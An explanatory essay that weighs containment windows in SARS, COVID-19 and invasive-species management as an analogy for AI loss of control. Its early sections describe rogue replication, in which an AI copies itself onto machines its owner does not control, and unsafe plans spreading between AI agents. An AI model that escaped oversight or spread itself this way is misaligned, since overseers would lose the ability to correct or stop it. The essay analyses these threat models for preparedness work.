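# Containment windows in epidemics and biological invasions as an analogy for AI loss of control

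## The argument from containment windows

A containment window is the period in which the available response capacity can still stop a threat from spreading. Containment stopped one coronavirus but not another. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) began infecting people in southern China in November 2002 and spread abroad along air routes the following February. Health authorities isolated the sick and quarantined their contacts. On 5 July 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced in its *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) that every known chain of transmission had been broken. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) lists 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths. SARS-CoV-2, the related virus that causes COVID-19, appeared in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. Governments used the same measures on far more people, but the virus killed millions and still circulates,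 as Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*.

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think that an AI system beyond human control would present the same kind of window. For a short time a modest effort could stop it, and for a long time afterward hardly anything could. Most of the vocabulary in this analogy comes from people who fight diseases and pests.

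### The borrowed vocabulary

A threat spreads, in the sense used here, when instances of it give rise to others. A virus spreads this way because it makes copies of itself, so the number of new cases depends on the number of existing ones, whereas an oil slick widens without producing more oil. Epidemiologists measure how fast cases multiply with the reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that one case causes. An outbreak grows while R stays above 1 and dies out when R stays below 1.

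The speed of an epidemic depends on both R and the time between a case and the cases it causes. If every case infects R others after T days, the doubling time for new cases is T × ln 2 / ln R days. In *Can we contain the COVID-19 outbreak with the same measures* (March 2020), Wilder-Smith, Chiew and Lee quote an early estimate for COVID-19 of R = 2.2 with 7.5 days between successive cases, which gives a doubling time of just under a week. Their figures for SARS are similar, with an R of 2.2 to 3.6 and 8 to 12 days between cases, and also give about a week.

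Pest managers sort their options by how far the invader has got, and they draw them along an invasion curve, a diagram of an invader's spread over time:

- Prevention keeps the threat from arriving or arising at all.
- Eradication removes every individual of a spreading population from an area, with none coming back in.
- Containment keeps the population inside a line, or slows its advance, without removing it.
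- Asset protection defends chosen people, places or systems from a threat that is now permanent.

Epidemiologists have a similar ranking of goals but use different terms. Thompson and colleagues list three things a government may mean when it calls an outbreak "under control". The first is no transmission within a defined area, which was the aim against Ebola in sub-Saharan Africa and corresponds to eradication. The second is holding R below 1, as the United Kingdom tried to do with mpox in 2022–2023 after judging local elimination impossible in that time. The third is keeping severe cases below some threshold, as the COVID-19 lockdowns did to protect hospitals, which corresponds to asset protection. Writers on SARS usually say that the world "contained" it, but a pest manager would say the world eradicated it, at least from humans.

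AI loss of control is harder to define. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) use the phrase for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that most such definitions never explain what control is. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, people can lose some control to AI of quite modest ability, because an AI can disrupt people's control without gaining any itself.

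That is a reasonable point about what people should care about, but a response team needs something it can stop. The containment-window argument therefore needs the narrower sense of loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system. This need not involve spread. Operators might lose control of a system that runs in a single data centre, which would be more like a fire in one building than an epidemic. Spread happens in one of two ways. In rogue replication, an AI system runs and copies itself on machines that its owner does not control. In behavioural contagion between agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves), an unsafe plan passes from one agent to another through messages or shared files, while the models stay the same.

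### Five premises and a conclusion

Parts of the argument appear in several fields. In the essay *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Krakovna (2020) drew on governments' failure to act on early warnings of COVID-19 to predict how institutions would handle gradually improving AI. In the law journal article *Python Hunting*, Stone and Stone (2026) compare abandoned AI-driven machines to the Burmese pythons that pet owners probably released into the Florida Everglades. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), security researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, model the spread of unsafe plans between AI agents as an epidemic with a reproduction number.

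Put together and stripped down, the argument runs:

1. The threat grows by reproducing.
2. Stopping it early is cheap, and stopping it late is expensive or impossible.
3. Detection comes late.
4. The people who detect it first have reasons to stay silent, and institutions act late.
5. An AI system out of control would share these features.

The conclusion is that the capacity to respond must exist before the event, and that whoever holds it must use it on weak evidence.

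Simple arithmetic shows how the conclusion is supposed to follow. If a threat starts from one case and doubles every D days, and responders can cope with at most K cases, the window closes after D × log₂ K days. That period has to cover the detection lag (the time between the threat's arrival and its recognition by someone able to respond), the time it takes to decide, and the time it takes to mobilise. With weekly doubling and a capacity of 1,000 cases, the window lasts about 70 days. A tenfold increase in capacity extends it to about 93 days, and detecting the threat 23 days sooner would gain the same amount of time. Building capacity after detection uses up days in the window, which is the case for building it beforehand. Waiting a week for better evidence lets the number of cases double, which is the case for acting on weak evidence.

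Real outbreaks spread less evenly than this. Five superspreading events drove the SARS outbreak in Singapore, and in Taiwan a lapse in infection control at one hospital turned a slow trickle of cases into the third-largest outbreak in the world. Still, the SARS record supports the claim that containment takes more effort as an outbreak grows. Canada had 251 probable cases, and Toronto's health department alone identified 23,103 contacts who needed quarantine, roughly 92 for each Canadian case. By 28 February 2020, COVID-19 had passed 82,000 confirmed cases, and tracing at that ratio would have meant finding some 7.5 million people. China had by then turned to a blunter measure, locking down more than 60 million residents in more than 20 cities.

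Detection was also late in the SARS outbreak, even though the outbreak was eventually contained. The first known case fell ill in the city of Foshan on 16 November 2002. According to the chronology in WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003), the organisation received the Chinese Ministry of Health's report of 305 cases and 5 deaths 87 days later, on 11 February 2003. These dates do not explain the delay, so the claim about reasons for silence needs separate evidence.

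But SARS is awkward evidence for the conclusion. WHO learned of the outbreak nearly three months after it began, and health authorities still contained it. They also built much of their capacity during the outbreak, including a 1,000-bed hospital that Beijing put up within a week. In 2020 the world was much better prepared. Wilder-Smith and colleagues note that diagnostic tests were available globally within two weeks of the first reports from China, and that China's response was more open and started much earlier in the outbreak than in 2003. Containment of COVID-19 failed anyway. If preparation before the event decided the outcome, the two results should have been reversed.

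Defenders of the argument have two replies with some force. The first is that SARS was only narrowly contained. WHO's David Heymann said in July 2003 that the end had come "just in time", with health systems at every major outbreak site at the limits of their capacity, and WHO described the measures as difficult to sustain. The second is that SARS spread slowly. It produced 305 reported cases in its first 87 known days, which is about eight doublings. SARS-CoV-2 went from its first documented case to about 80,000 in roughly the same time, about sixteen doublings, even though the largest quarantine in history was in place for the last weeks of that period. (Case counts depend on testing, so neither figure is exact.) Only slow threats leave time to improvise, and nobody knows beforehand whether a threat will be slow. These replies support a weaker conclusion, that capacity matters when the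 threat is of a kind that capacity can stop. How far this applies to AI therefore depends a good deal on what kind of threat a runaway AI would be.

### How to judge an argument by analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reviews philosophers' main accounts of analogical argument. Such an argument starts from a feature of a source, which people understand fairly well, and infers that a target, which they understand less well, has a corresponding feature. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes named three groups of features to consider. The positive analogy contains the features that the source and target are known to share, and the negative analogy contains the known differences. The neutral analogy contains features of the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. The feature that the argument tries to establish in the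 target always starts in this third group.

Counting the similarities and differences between two cases does little to settle whether an analogy holds. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but they do little to explain why the Earth has life.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out source and target in a table and examined the links within each column as well as the resemblances between columns. She required that the links in the source be causal and that no essential property of the source be among its known differences from the target. For instance, physicists had modelled heat as a flowing fluid, and on Hesse's view that analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids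 flow. Paul Bartha's 2010 account drops the demand for strict causation, which would rule out analogies in mathematics. It requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the result, and reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it.

The inference from SARS to COVID-19 was itself an argument by analogy, and it is a good trial of Bartha's test because we know the outcome. In early 2020 the known similarities, or positive analogy, were extensive. Wilder-Smith and colleagues list an 86% similarity between the two genomes, a probable origin in bats, the same receptor for entering human cells, the same main route of transmission through respiratory droplets and a median incubation period of about five days. These similarities might suggest that the measures that stopped SARS would also stop COVID-19.

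Bartha's question is why those measures had worked. They worked because SARS patients shed most virus 6 to 11 days after falling ill, when doctors could easily identify them, and because isolating patients within four days of their first symptoms clearly cut the number of people they infected. The measures depended on visible illness coming before most transmission, and the receptor and the bat origin played no part. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) had set out to identify the general properties that decide whether isolation and contact tracing succeed, and the share of transmission from people without symptoms was central to their answer. At first it was unknown whether COVID-19 followed the same order as SARS. In early 2020, preliminary evidence pointed to transmission in the early phase of illness. Wilder-Smith and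 colleagues correctly concluded that success would depend on the differences between the diseases rather than the similarities, since this one difference outweighed all the similarities listed.

The same question shows that much of the material in the AI argument is irrelevant. A containment window is narrow when growth is proportional to size, the work of responding rises with size, and recognition is slow compared with growth. None of these conditions requires the threat to be alive, so it does not matter that an AI system has no genes. Nor would it help the argument if AI systems came to resemble animals more closely, a prospect that Stone and Stone discuss at length.

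The premises differ in how well they carry over to AI. Late action by institutions carries over most easily, because the institutions would consist of the same sort of people in both cases. Slow recognition has fair support. Somani and colleagues find that detection relies on tests before release and monitoring by developers, with little independent checking, and that no clear threshold exists for treating an incident as an emergency. Growth by reproduction has the weakest support. Wu and colleagues, who take the epidemic comparison furthest, state that they have not demonstrated a self-sustaining outbreak among agents. For now this feature of the analogy is neutral, meaning it is not known whether it holds for AI, and without it there is no doubling time and no closing window.

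How strong the analogy must be depends on what people use it to justify. An analogy can show that an idea deserves investigation, or it can make the idea more probable. The first use is enough to justify building detection systems and rehearsing a response, which cost little compared with the possible loss. Shutting down valuable systems on weak evidence requires an analogy that makes the idea more probable, and there the philosopher of science John Norton's objection applies. He holds that no general rule licenses inferences from one domain to another, and that each such inference rests on particular facts about the target. On that view, people can use the history of epidemics to identify which facts about AI systems to look for, namely how fast they copy themselves, who would notice and how much effort removal takes, but not to establish those facts.

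## What makes a spreading threat containable

For several diseases, epidemiologists have measured the growth rate, the detection lag and the work each case requires. A short formula connects the three.

### The length of the window

A containment window is a race between growth and response. The earlier formula for its length assumed a single starting case. With N₀ cases at the start and a doubling time of T days, there are N₀ × 2^(t/T) cases after t days. If responders can do the whole job (for a disease, finding each patient, isolating them and tracing their contacts) for at most C cases, growth overtakes them after

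T × log₂(C/N₀) days.

The logarithm is the number of doublings that fit between N₀ and C. The usable time is this length minus the detection lag.

If an outbreak starts with one case and doubles every 5 days, and responders can handle 1,000 cases, the containment window lasts about 50 days, because 1,000 cases is almost exactly ten doublings. If detection takes 40 days, responders have about 10 days left and already face about 256 cases. Doubling their capacity to 2,000 cases adds 5 days. Detecting the outbreak on day 20 instead of day 40 adds 20 days, which would otherwise require capacity for 16,000 cases. Slower growth also helps, because the window is proportional to the doubling time. With a doubling time of 6 days, the window would last about 60 days, and detection on day 40 would leave about 20 days instead of 10.

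Earlier detection and slower growth buy more time than extra capacity if the detection lag is fixed, but the lag often depends on growth. People tend to recognise an outbreak once there are enough cases to look odd, and a slower outbreak takes longer to reach that number. If recognition comes at M cases and responders can handle at most C, the usable time is T × log₂(C/M), where T is the doubling time. With M at 256 and C at 1,024, slowing the doubling time from 5 days to 6 gains only 2 days, rather than the 10 it would gain with a fixed lag. Halving M then adds exactly as much time as doubling C, so the case for detection rests on its needing fewer resources. Spotting an outbreak at 16 cases may take one alert laboratory, while handling 16,000 cases takes a very large number of contact tracers.

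Monitoring remains useful after a threat is first detected. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulates a government that tightens or loosens its measures as case counts change. In the simulation, cutting the delay in those counts from 14 days to 2 reduced total cases by 80% and slightly lowered the average strictness of the measures.

Nobody knows the doubling time T at the start of a real outbreak. In *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, Biggerstaff, Cowling and colleagues (2020) collected 11 estimates from the first weeks of COVID-19, which ranged from 2.3 to 7.4 days. For one initial case and a capacity of 1,000, that range gives a window of 23 to 74 days. If the outbreak took 40 days to notice, the window would already have been closed for 17 days at the shortest doubling time,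 but would have 34 days left at the longest.

In Europe, the true figure was near the bad end of the range. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that cases there doubled about every 3 days before governments intervened. At that rate, cases can grow eightfold in 9 days. They also found that the effect of physical distancing took at least 9 days to show up in the data, because people fall ill and reach hospital some time after infection. The formula leaves out this delay. Responders with 10 days left would learn whether their first attempt had worked just as the window closed.

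Pellis and colleagues complain that public discussion focused instead on R, which does not by itself determine how fast an epidemic grows. One early study derived an R of 2.2 from a doubling time of 7.4 days, but the same R also fits an epidemic that doubles every 3.5 days. R does determine the share of transmission that responders must prevent, which is 1 − 1/R. Whether they can prevent that much is a separate question from how long they have to do it.

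### Spread before symptoms

The window formula assumes that responders who reach a case in time can stop it from spreading. Fraser and colleagues worked out when this assumption fails. Their model tracks how infectious a person is on each day after infection and how likely they are to have no symptoms yet. Together these give θ (theta), the share of all transmission that comes from people who have not yet developed symptoms or never will.

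If responders isolate a fraction ε of patients as soon as symptoms appear, R falls to R × (1 − ε + εθ), where θ is the share of transmission that happens before symptoms. With perfect isolation (ε = 1), this becomes R × θ, the number of people an average case infects before showing symptoms. If that number is above 1, the outbreak grows even when every patient with symptoms is isolated. Isolation alone can therefore work only if θ is below 1/R.

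Fraser and colleagues estimated both numbers for four viruses. The fourth column below is 1/θ, the value of R above which even perfect isolation fails.

| Disease | R without control | θ | Isolation fails if R exceeds | Conclusion of Fraser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 (Hong Kong) | under 11% | 9 or more | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | 5 or more | Isolation with contact tracing is enough |
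| Pandemic influenza | at most 21 | 30–50% | 2 to 3.3 | Very hard to control, even with 90% quarantine and tracing |
| HIV | above 1, at most about 5 | over 80% | 1 to 1.25 | Isolation and tracing do little |

R alone would give the wrong order for how hard these diseases are to contain. Smallpox spreads more readily than HIV but is far easier to stop, because most of its transmission happens after the rash appears. The smallpox result contradicted other models of the time, and Fraser and colleagues attributed the disagreement largely to the high values of θ that those models had assumed. The figure of 21 for influenza comes from an outbreak in a boys' boarding school and is an upper limit rather than a typical value.

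Isolation is never perfect in practice, and the margin for error is smaller than the table suggests. With an R of 3 and a θ of 10%, perfect isolation of SARS patients would reduce R to 0.3. If responders miss a quarter of the patients, R falls only to 0.98. Contact tracing can partly make up for imperfect isolation. When isolation is more than 90% effective, tracing can cut transmission by up to a further factor of four, but neither measure makes any difference at very high values of θ.

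Delay raises the effective θ, the share of infections that isolation cannot prevent. If patients spend two days at home before they reach a hospital, isolating them there cannot prevent the infections they cause in those days. The effective θ therefore depends partly on the responders. In Hong Kong, the delay before SARS patients entered hospital shrank during the outbreak, as officials urged people to report symptoms early.

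*Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* (Thompson, Lovell-Read and Obolski, 2020) shows how much delay matters. Among 212 early patients, most of them in China, the average time from first symptoms to hospital fell from about 6.5 days to about 2 within three weeks. At an R of 2, that improvement would have stopped growth only if less than 27% of transmission had initially come from people with few symptoms. At an R of 3 the limit was 3%, compared with 33% under perfect isolation. A study cited in the paper estimated that between a third and a half of COVID-19 transmission was presymptomatic.

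Fraser and colleagues hoped that epidemiologists could measure R and θ from the first few hundred cases and so predict early whether simple measures would succeed. But in the worked example above, the outbreak doesn't reach a few hundred cases until about day 40, when four-fifths of the window has passed. The value of θ also changes as the response improves. If 10% of transmission comes from people with few symptoms, and hospitals halve the delay before admission, that share rises to 18% because everyone else transmits less. A high θ measured in the middle of an outbreak may therefore be a sign that the response is working.

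Epidemiologists also describe the problem as a gap between the latent period, which runs from infection until a person becomes infectious, and the incubation period, which runs from infection until symptoms appear. People with SARS developed symptoms before they became infectious, while people with COVID-19 became infectious first. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* (Demers, Fagan and colleagues, 2023) modelled three COVID-19 variants and a range of hypothetical diseases, with gaps in both directions and a fixed number of tests per day. The more transmission occurred before symptoms, the harder the disease was to control.

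Their advice on whom to test depends on how transmissible the disease is and how long its latent period lasts. When transmission is hidden, testing people who look healthy is sometimes best, but in other cases the best plan shifted tests toward the visibly ill. This is probably because most people who look healthy are healthy, so testing them uses up scarce tests and finds few infections.

The gap also affects how much a given response capacity can contain. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* simulates an outbreak in which responders can vaccinate at most 40 people a day around known cases. With the same capacity, the epidemic was larger when more transmission happened just before the rash. So C and θ are not really independent, and the window formula, which treats C as a given, makes threats that spread unseen look more containable than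 they are.

### Simulated outbreaks

*Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts* (Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) combines most of these factors in one simulation. It was published on 28 February 2020, when many countries had only a handful of cases. Each simulated case has a random number of potential infections, which averages R but varies so widely that most cases infect nobody and a few infect many. Each potential infection has a date and happens only if the source is not yet isolated by then. Traced contacts isolate as soon as they fall ill, while untraced cases isolate after a delay that averages about 4 days in one scenario and 9 in the other.

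Hellewell and colleagues simulated outbreaks that started from 5, 20 or 40 cases, with R at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 and tracers finding anywhere from none to all of the contacts. They ran every combination 1,000 times, and counted an outbreak as controlled if nobody caught the virus between weeks 12 and 16, and as uncontrolled if it reached 5,000 cases.

To control most outbreaks, tracers had to find more than 70% of contacts at an R of 2.5 and more than 90% at an R of 3.5. At an R of 1.5, finding less than half was usually enough. With 5 starting cases, the chance of control was above 50% even with modest tracing, but with 40 starting cases and an R of 2.5 or 3.5, control was feasible only if less than 1% of transmission happened before symptoms. At a doubling time of 5 days, 5 cases become 40 in 15 days.

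The central scenario had 20 starting cases, an R of 2.5, the shorter delay, 15% of transmission before symptoms and no infections without symptoms. Tracing 80% of contacts then controlled 89% of outbreaks. With the longer delay and everything else the same, the share controlled fell to 31%. With the shorter delay but one infection in ten never producing noticeable symptoms, it fell to 37%. A health department could do little with extra staff to make up for a loss that large.

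Some of the assumptions favor containment. Isolation works perfectly, every patient with symptoms is eventually found, and tracers can handle any number of contacts. Yet controlled outbreaks often peaked at 25 to 100 cases a week, and at 20 contacts per case, 100 weekly cases would mean tracing 2,000 people a week. Other assumptions make containment harder, since nobody quarantines before falling ill and the public takes no precautions.

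The paper's summary states that highly effective tracing and isolation would be enough in most scenarios, while its discussion states that tracing and isolation alone would be insufficient in most plausible ones. Both statements can be true, because the first assumes highly effective tracing and the second depends on whether a health service could really find 80% or 90% of contacts, which a simulation cannot determine.

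### Slow but hidden, fast but obvious

A slow threat can still be hard to contain if it stays hidden. One that doubles once a year takes ten years to grow from one case to a thousand, but if the first carriers look healthy for ten years, the whole window passes before anyone detects the threat. HIV comes close to this. Fraser and colleagues concluded that finding AIDS patients, persuading them to stop risky behaviour and tracing their contacts would have done little against the early pandemic, because so much transmission happened before carriers were visibly ill.

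However, how much of a threat's spread is hidden depends on the tools used to detect it. Thompson and colleagues credit part of the later change in the course of HIV to programmes that test everyone and treat people as soon as they test positive, since treatment also reduces transmission. With a good test, the relevant θ is the share of transmission that occurs before a positive result, which can be far lower than the share that occurs before symptoms. Better detection can therefore make an uncontainable threat containable.

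Pneumonic plague runs its course quickly, so responders have only a short window to contain it. But each patient infects few others, and people usually catch it from plainly ill patients they are nursing, so responders can see the threat. *Epidemiologic Determinants for Modeling Pneumonic Plague Outbreaks* compares the course of past outbreaks with the dates on which authorities intervened. In every outbreak except Mukden in 1946, the measures worked and the only later cases were people who had caught the disease before the measures began.

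Even an obvious threat can go unnoticed when nobody expects it. *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology* (Hartfield and Alizon, 2013) describes an escape of smallpox from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, in 1966. Smallpox causes one of the most recognisable rashes in medicine, but it was no longer circulating in the United Kingdom, and nobody identified it until about the 45th case. When it escaped in the same city in 1978, responders quickly isolated the first patient and the one person that patient had infected, and it spread no further.

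### Outbreaks that die out by themselves

Many outbreaks end without any response. R is an average, and the first few cases may happen to infect nobody. In the simplest model, where individuals do not differ in how much they transmit, the probability that an outbreak with I cases dies out by chance is (1/R)^I. At an R of 2, an outbreak dies out half the time from one case, 3% of the time from five cases, and about once in a thousand times from ten.

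Hartfield and Alizon use this to define an outbreak threshold, the number of cases beyond which an outbreak is unlikely to die out by chance. The chance of extinction falls below 1% at about 7 cases when R is 2, and at about 21 when R is 1.25. Superspreading raises the threshold, because an outbreak that depends on a few highly infectious people can easily die out before it reaches one of them. With variation as large as in SARS, it takes about four times as many cases to make an outbreak certain, but such an outbreak grows faster once it takes off.

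The threshold beyond which an outbreak is unlikely to die out by chance is estimated at about 9 cases for the 1966 smallpox escape and about 27 for SARS in Singapore. Singapore had detected 57 cases when it brought in strict measures on 22 March 2003, though it is unclear how many of those people were still infectious. Both outbreaks had passed the threshold, but health authorities still stopped SARS in Singapore, so deliberate containment can work well past that point.

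This makes early successes hard to interpret. In the simulations by Hellewell and colleagues, more than 40% of outbreaks that began with 5 cases ended without contact tracing, through a combination of chance and isolation of the ill. A health department that stamps out a five-case cluster therefore can't know from that cluster alone whether its work helped or it was lucky. Estimates of R are little help at this stage. Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues (2021) explain in *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* that these estimates are unreliable while case numbers are small, because chance and the habits of a few people dominate them.

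When R is below 1, every chain of infection eventually dies out, so containment has no deadline. This is currently true of H5N1 bird flu in humans. *Estimates of epidemiological parameters for H5N1 influenza in humans* puts its R below 0.2, which means that one human infection leads on average to fewer than 0.25 further infections in total. But R can rise, because natural selection in a new host favours mutations that make a virus spread better. Thompson and colleagues warn that a pathogen may not remain controllable with the few measures that work at first.

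### A falling probability

Real containment windows don't close on an exact date like the one the formula gives. The most basic reason is that responders have to stop every chain of infection, and the number of chains keeps growing. If they have a 99% chance of stopping any single chain, they have a 95% chance of stopping all of 5 separate chains, an 82% chance with 20 chains and a 67% chance with 40. Simulations by Hellewell and colleagues show a similar pattern. Tracing 80% of contacts controlled 89% of outbreaks that started from 20 cases. Doubling the number of chains should square that figure, giving 79%, and they report control in fewer than 80% of outbreaks that started from 40 cases. The simulations had no limit on capacity, so the odds fell without any deadline having passed.

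Chance also makes the size of an outbreak on a given day vary. *Stochastic modeling of intra- and inter-hospital transmission*, a study of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) in South Korea, simulates outbreaks that each start from one case under identical conditions. Of these outbreaks, 95% had between 0 and 315 further cases, and small outbreaks were the most likely. The real Korean outbreak of 2015 was in the top tenth of that range. Someone who knew R, T and C exactly on the first day still could not have predicted when the window would close.

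In a few models, containment does fail at something like a sharp threshold, set by the capacity of the response. In *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, tracers can handle only so many contacts a day. Beyond that limit, delays build up, and once they exceed the roughly 4 days between one infection and the next, tracing achieves nothing. *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing* compares two outbreaks that differ only slightly in R. Testing and tracing suppress the outbreak when R is 2.3. When R is 2.7 they nearly suppress it, but cases rise slowly until they exhaust the supply of tests, and about half the population eventually catches the disease.

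Not every model shows such a sharp change at the limit. In *A mathematical model to assess the effectiveness of test-trace-isolate-and-quarantine under limited capacities*, spread accelerated only moderately past the limit, though this could still do lasting harm, and the size of the acceleration depended on the assumptions. Where there is a sharp threshold, it is a certain number of cases, and when an outbreak reaches it is a matter of chance.

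Repeated introductions make a threat harder to contain. *Inflow restrictions can prevent epidemics when contact tracing efforts are effective* describes a country whose contact tracers can cope with each imported case but not with too many at once. Restricting travel lowers the chance that they are overloaded, but it would make no important difference if tracing capacity were unlimited. The risk from repeated introductions also adds up when nobody responds. At an R of 1.25, a single imported case then has only a 20% chance of starting a lasting outbreak, but after ten such cases the chance that at least one has done so is 89%.

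## The invasion curve and the evidence behind it

Epidemiologists calculate how a containment window closes, but pest managers usually show it in a diagram called the invasion curve. The curve includes a claim that the epidemic models lack, that a dollar spent early in an invasion achieves far more than a dollar spent late. The premise that a threat is cheap to stop early and expensive to stop late comes in good part from this diagram.

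### A diagram from Victoria

Agencies in other countries have copied the version of the invasion curve in the *Invasive Plants and Animals Policy Framework* (2010), published by the government of the Australian state of Victoria. It plots the area a species occupies against time. The S-shaped curve rises slowly while the species has a few local populations, climbs steeply as they multiply, and levels off once the species fills its potential range. The time axis has no units, so the diagram shows the order of events but not how long anyone has to act.

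The four stages run from left to right along the curve. Prevention gives way to eradication once a species can reproduce and spread unassisted, so a caged pet snake falls under prevention. Containment includes destroying small outlying infestations, and its cost may continue indefinitely. Under asset protection, managers address any threat to a valued place, including soil erosion and salinity.

According to the diagram, a dollar is supposed to return $100 when spent on prevention, $25 on eradication, $5 to $10 on containment and $1 to $5 on asset protection.

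Both the curve and its numbers changed as other organisations reused them. *Stop the Spread* (2021), from the Invasive Species Council of British Columbia, shows cost instead of area on the vertical axis. *Invasive species and stages of management*, from Canada's Invasive Species Centre, credits Victoria for its curve and puts returns on prevention at up to 100 times those from managing a species after it arrives. But Victoria's figure of 100 is the return per dollar spent on prevention. By Victoria's estimates, that is 4 times the return on eradication, and 100 times only the lowest return on asset protection. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity for governments, then reproduced the Canadian drawing.

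### Where the ratios come from

The Victorian framework cites no specific study for its four ratios, only "analyses of biosecurity programs", and the research it cites nearby only partly supports them. In an economic model of weeds in the grain industry, benefits were greatest when farmers tackled highly invasive weeds at low numbers. But an assessment of Australia's biological control of weeds since 1903, which mostly means releasing a weed's natural enemies, found a return of about $23 per dollar. Biological control usually targets widespread species, where the curve predicts low returns, so this figure is several times higher than the framework's ratio for that stage. The framework acknowledges this exception.

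Agriculture Victoria's 2015 *Invasive Species Regulatory Improvement Study* describes the higher returns on the left of the curve as an "assumption" and warns that the curve is no substitute for cost-benefit analysis of individual projects. The study also found that 40 to 60% of the state's spending had gone on established species, partly because residents cared about the weeds and rabbits they could see. A later Victorian document, Edendale's *Eastern Region Pest Animal Strategy 2020 2030*, labels the curve's ratios "indicative only".

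Older Australian estimates of the return on eradication vary widely. The Parliament of Australia's *Cost of responding to invasive species* (2004) reports a return of 25 to 1 for eradicating red imported fire ants from Queensland, which matches the number on the curve, although the Victorian framework does not cite it. Government economists forecast that ratio in 2001 for a five-year programme costing A$124 million, assuming it would succeed. With a one in two chance of success, the expected return would be nearer 12 to 1. More than twenty years later, Queensland was still trying to eradicate the ants. The estimated return for eradicating branched broomrape, a parasitic weed, was 7.9 to 1.

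The same parliamentary report compares what A$1 million buys under different options, and the ranking depends on which benefits are counted. Eradicating new outbreaks of potential weeds secured 83 native species. Limiting the spread of *Phytophthora*, a microbe that kills plants, secured 35, and clearing a widespread weed by machine and herbicide secured 7, which is the order the curve predicts. But limiting *Phytophthora*, a containment measure, returned 40 in other benefits per dollar, far more than eradicating new weeds (1.4) or clearing the widespread weed (0.3).

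Early eradication can be cheap relative to what it protects. On 27 March 1999, divers found black-striped mussels in a marina in Darwin, at densities that reached 23,650 per square metre. A survey six months earlier had found none. The Northern Territory government quarantined three infected marinas within days and treated the water with chlorine and copper sulphate, while staff tracked 420 boats that might carry the mussel elsewhere. The marinas reopened on 23 April with the mussels gone. The chemicals cost a little over A$2 million, and the pearl fishery at risk was worth A$40 million a year. But the marinas had locks and the authorities were willing to kill nearly everything inside them, and most incursions offer neither advantage.

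The order of the stages has decent support, with some large exceptions, but the four ratios are best read as a policy department's rule of thumb. Advocates can make the case for acting early without them. The Invasive Species Council (2026), an Australian campaign group, told a review of the country's environmental emergency agreement that a dollar spent on effective emergency eradication achieves more than a dollar spent managing an established invader. That claim depends on the eradication being effective, as the fire ants show.

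### Returns that somebody has measured

The most ambitious valuation covers Australia's whole biosecurity system. Dodd (2020), in *An ounce of biosecurity prevention is worth two pounds of cure*, estimated that the system would prevent A$314 billion of damage over 50 years, a return of 30 to 1, which implies costs of roughly A$10 billion.

Researchers can't switch off border inspection to measure its effect, so Dodd's team at the University of Melbourne estimated how many outbreaks to expect at current levels of trade, travel and interception. They then modelled how farms, forests and other assets would lose value over time with and without the biosecurity system. Starting from the assets avoids double counting, a common error when analysts add up the damage from each pest separately and may count the same pig as lost to two diseases. Agriculture accounted for A$210 billion of the avoided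 damage, and veterinary bills for cats and dogs accounted for A$18 billion.

Dodd's ratio is an average over the whole system, from inspecting parcels to eradicating incursions, so it cannot confirm either the 100 or the 25 on the curve. The ratio also depends on the model. Later work at the same research centre estimated the benefit at nearly A$250 billion over 30 years, but CEBRA's *Platform improvements, and the value of pre-border, post-border and marine biosecurity* now describes that figure as outdated because it leaves out marine pests and does not use current estimates of pest damage.

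Ross Cuthbert of Queen's University Belfast and colleagues compiled the reported worldwide costs of invasive species since 1960. The news site SciDev.Net summarised their results in *Invasive species prevention ‘could save trillions’* (2022). Recorded damage came to at least US$1,131 billion, and governments and others spent at least $95 billion on managing invasive species. About $73 billion of this spending went on control or eradication after an invasion had begun. They put spending before invasion at only $2.8 billion.

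These totals show that people spend late, but not what they would have gained by spending early. The damage is about 12 times the spending, but this doesn't mean that each dollar spent saves 12, because nobody knows how much damage the spending prevented or how much more spending would have prevented. Cuthbert and colleagues modeled the effect of delay. They found that management lagged behind reports of damage by 11 years on average, and estimated that this had cost an extra $1.2 trillion compared with acting at once. That is about as much as all the damage on record, so the model makes the strong assumption that the great majority of losses were avoidable.

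Welsh, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Approaches for estimating benefits and costs of interventions in plant biosecurity*, conclude that the value of prevention relative to later measures is much less certain than the trade-off between surveillance and eradication, because there are few data on the pests that fail to arrive. One of the better-documented preventive measures is an international rule that exporters must heat or fumigate wooden packaging, which added about $1.40 to the cost of an American pallet. Inspections at the US border before and after the rule suggest that it halved arrivals of wood-boring insects, and another estimate puts its net benefits above $11 billion by 2050.

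### Where the next dollar should go

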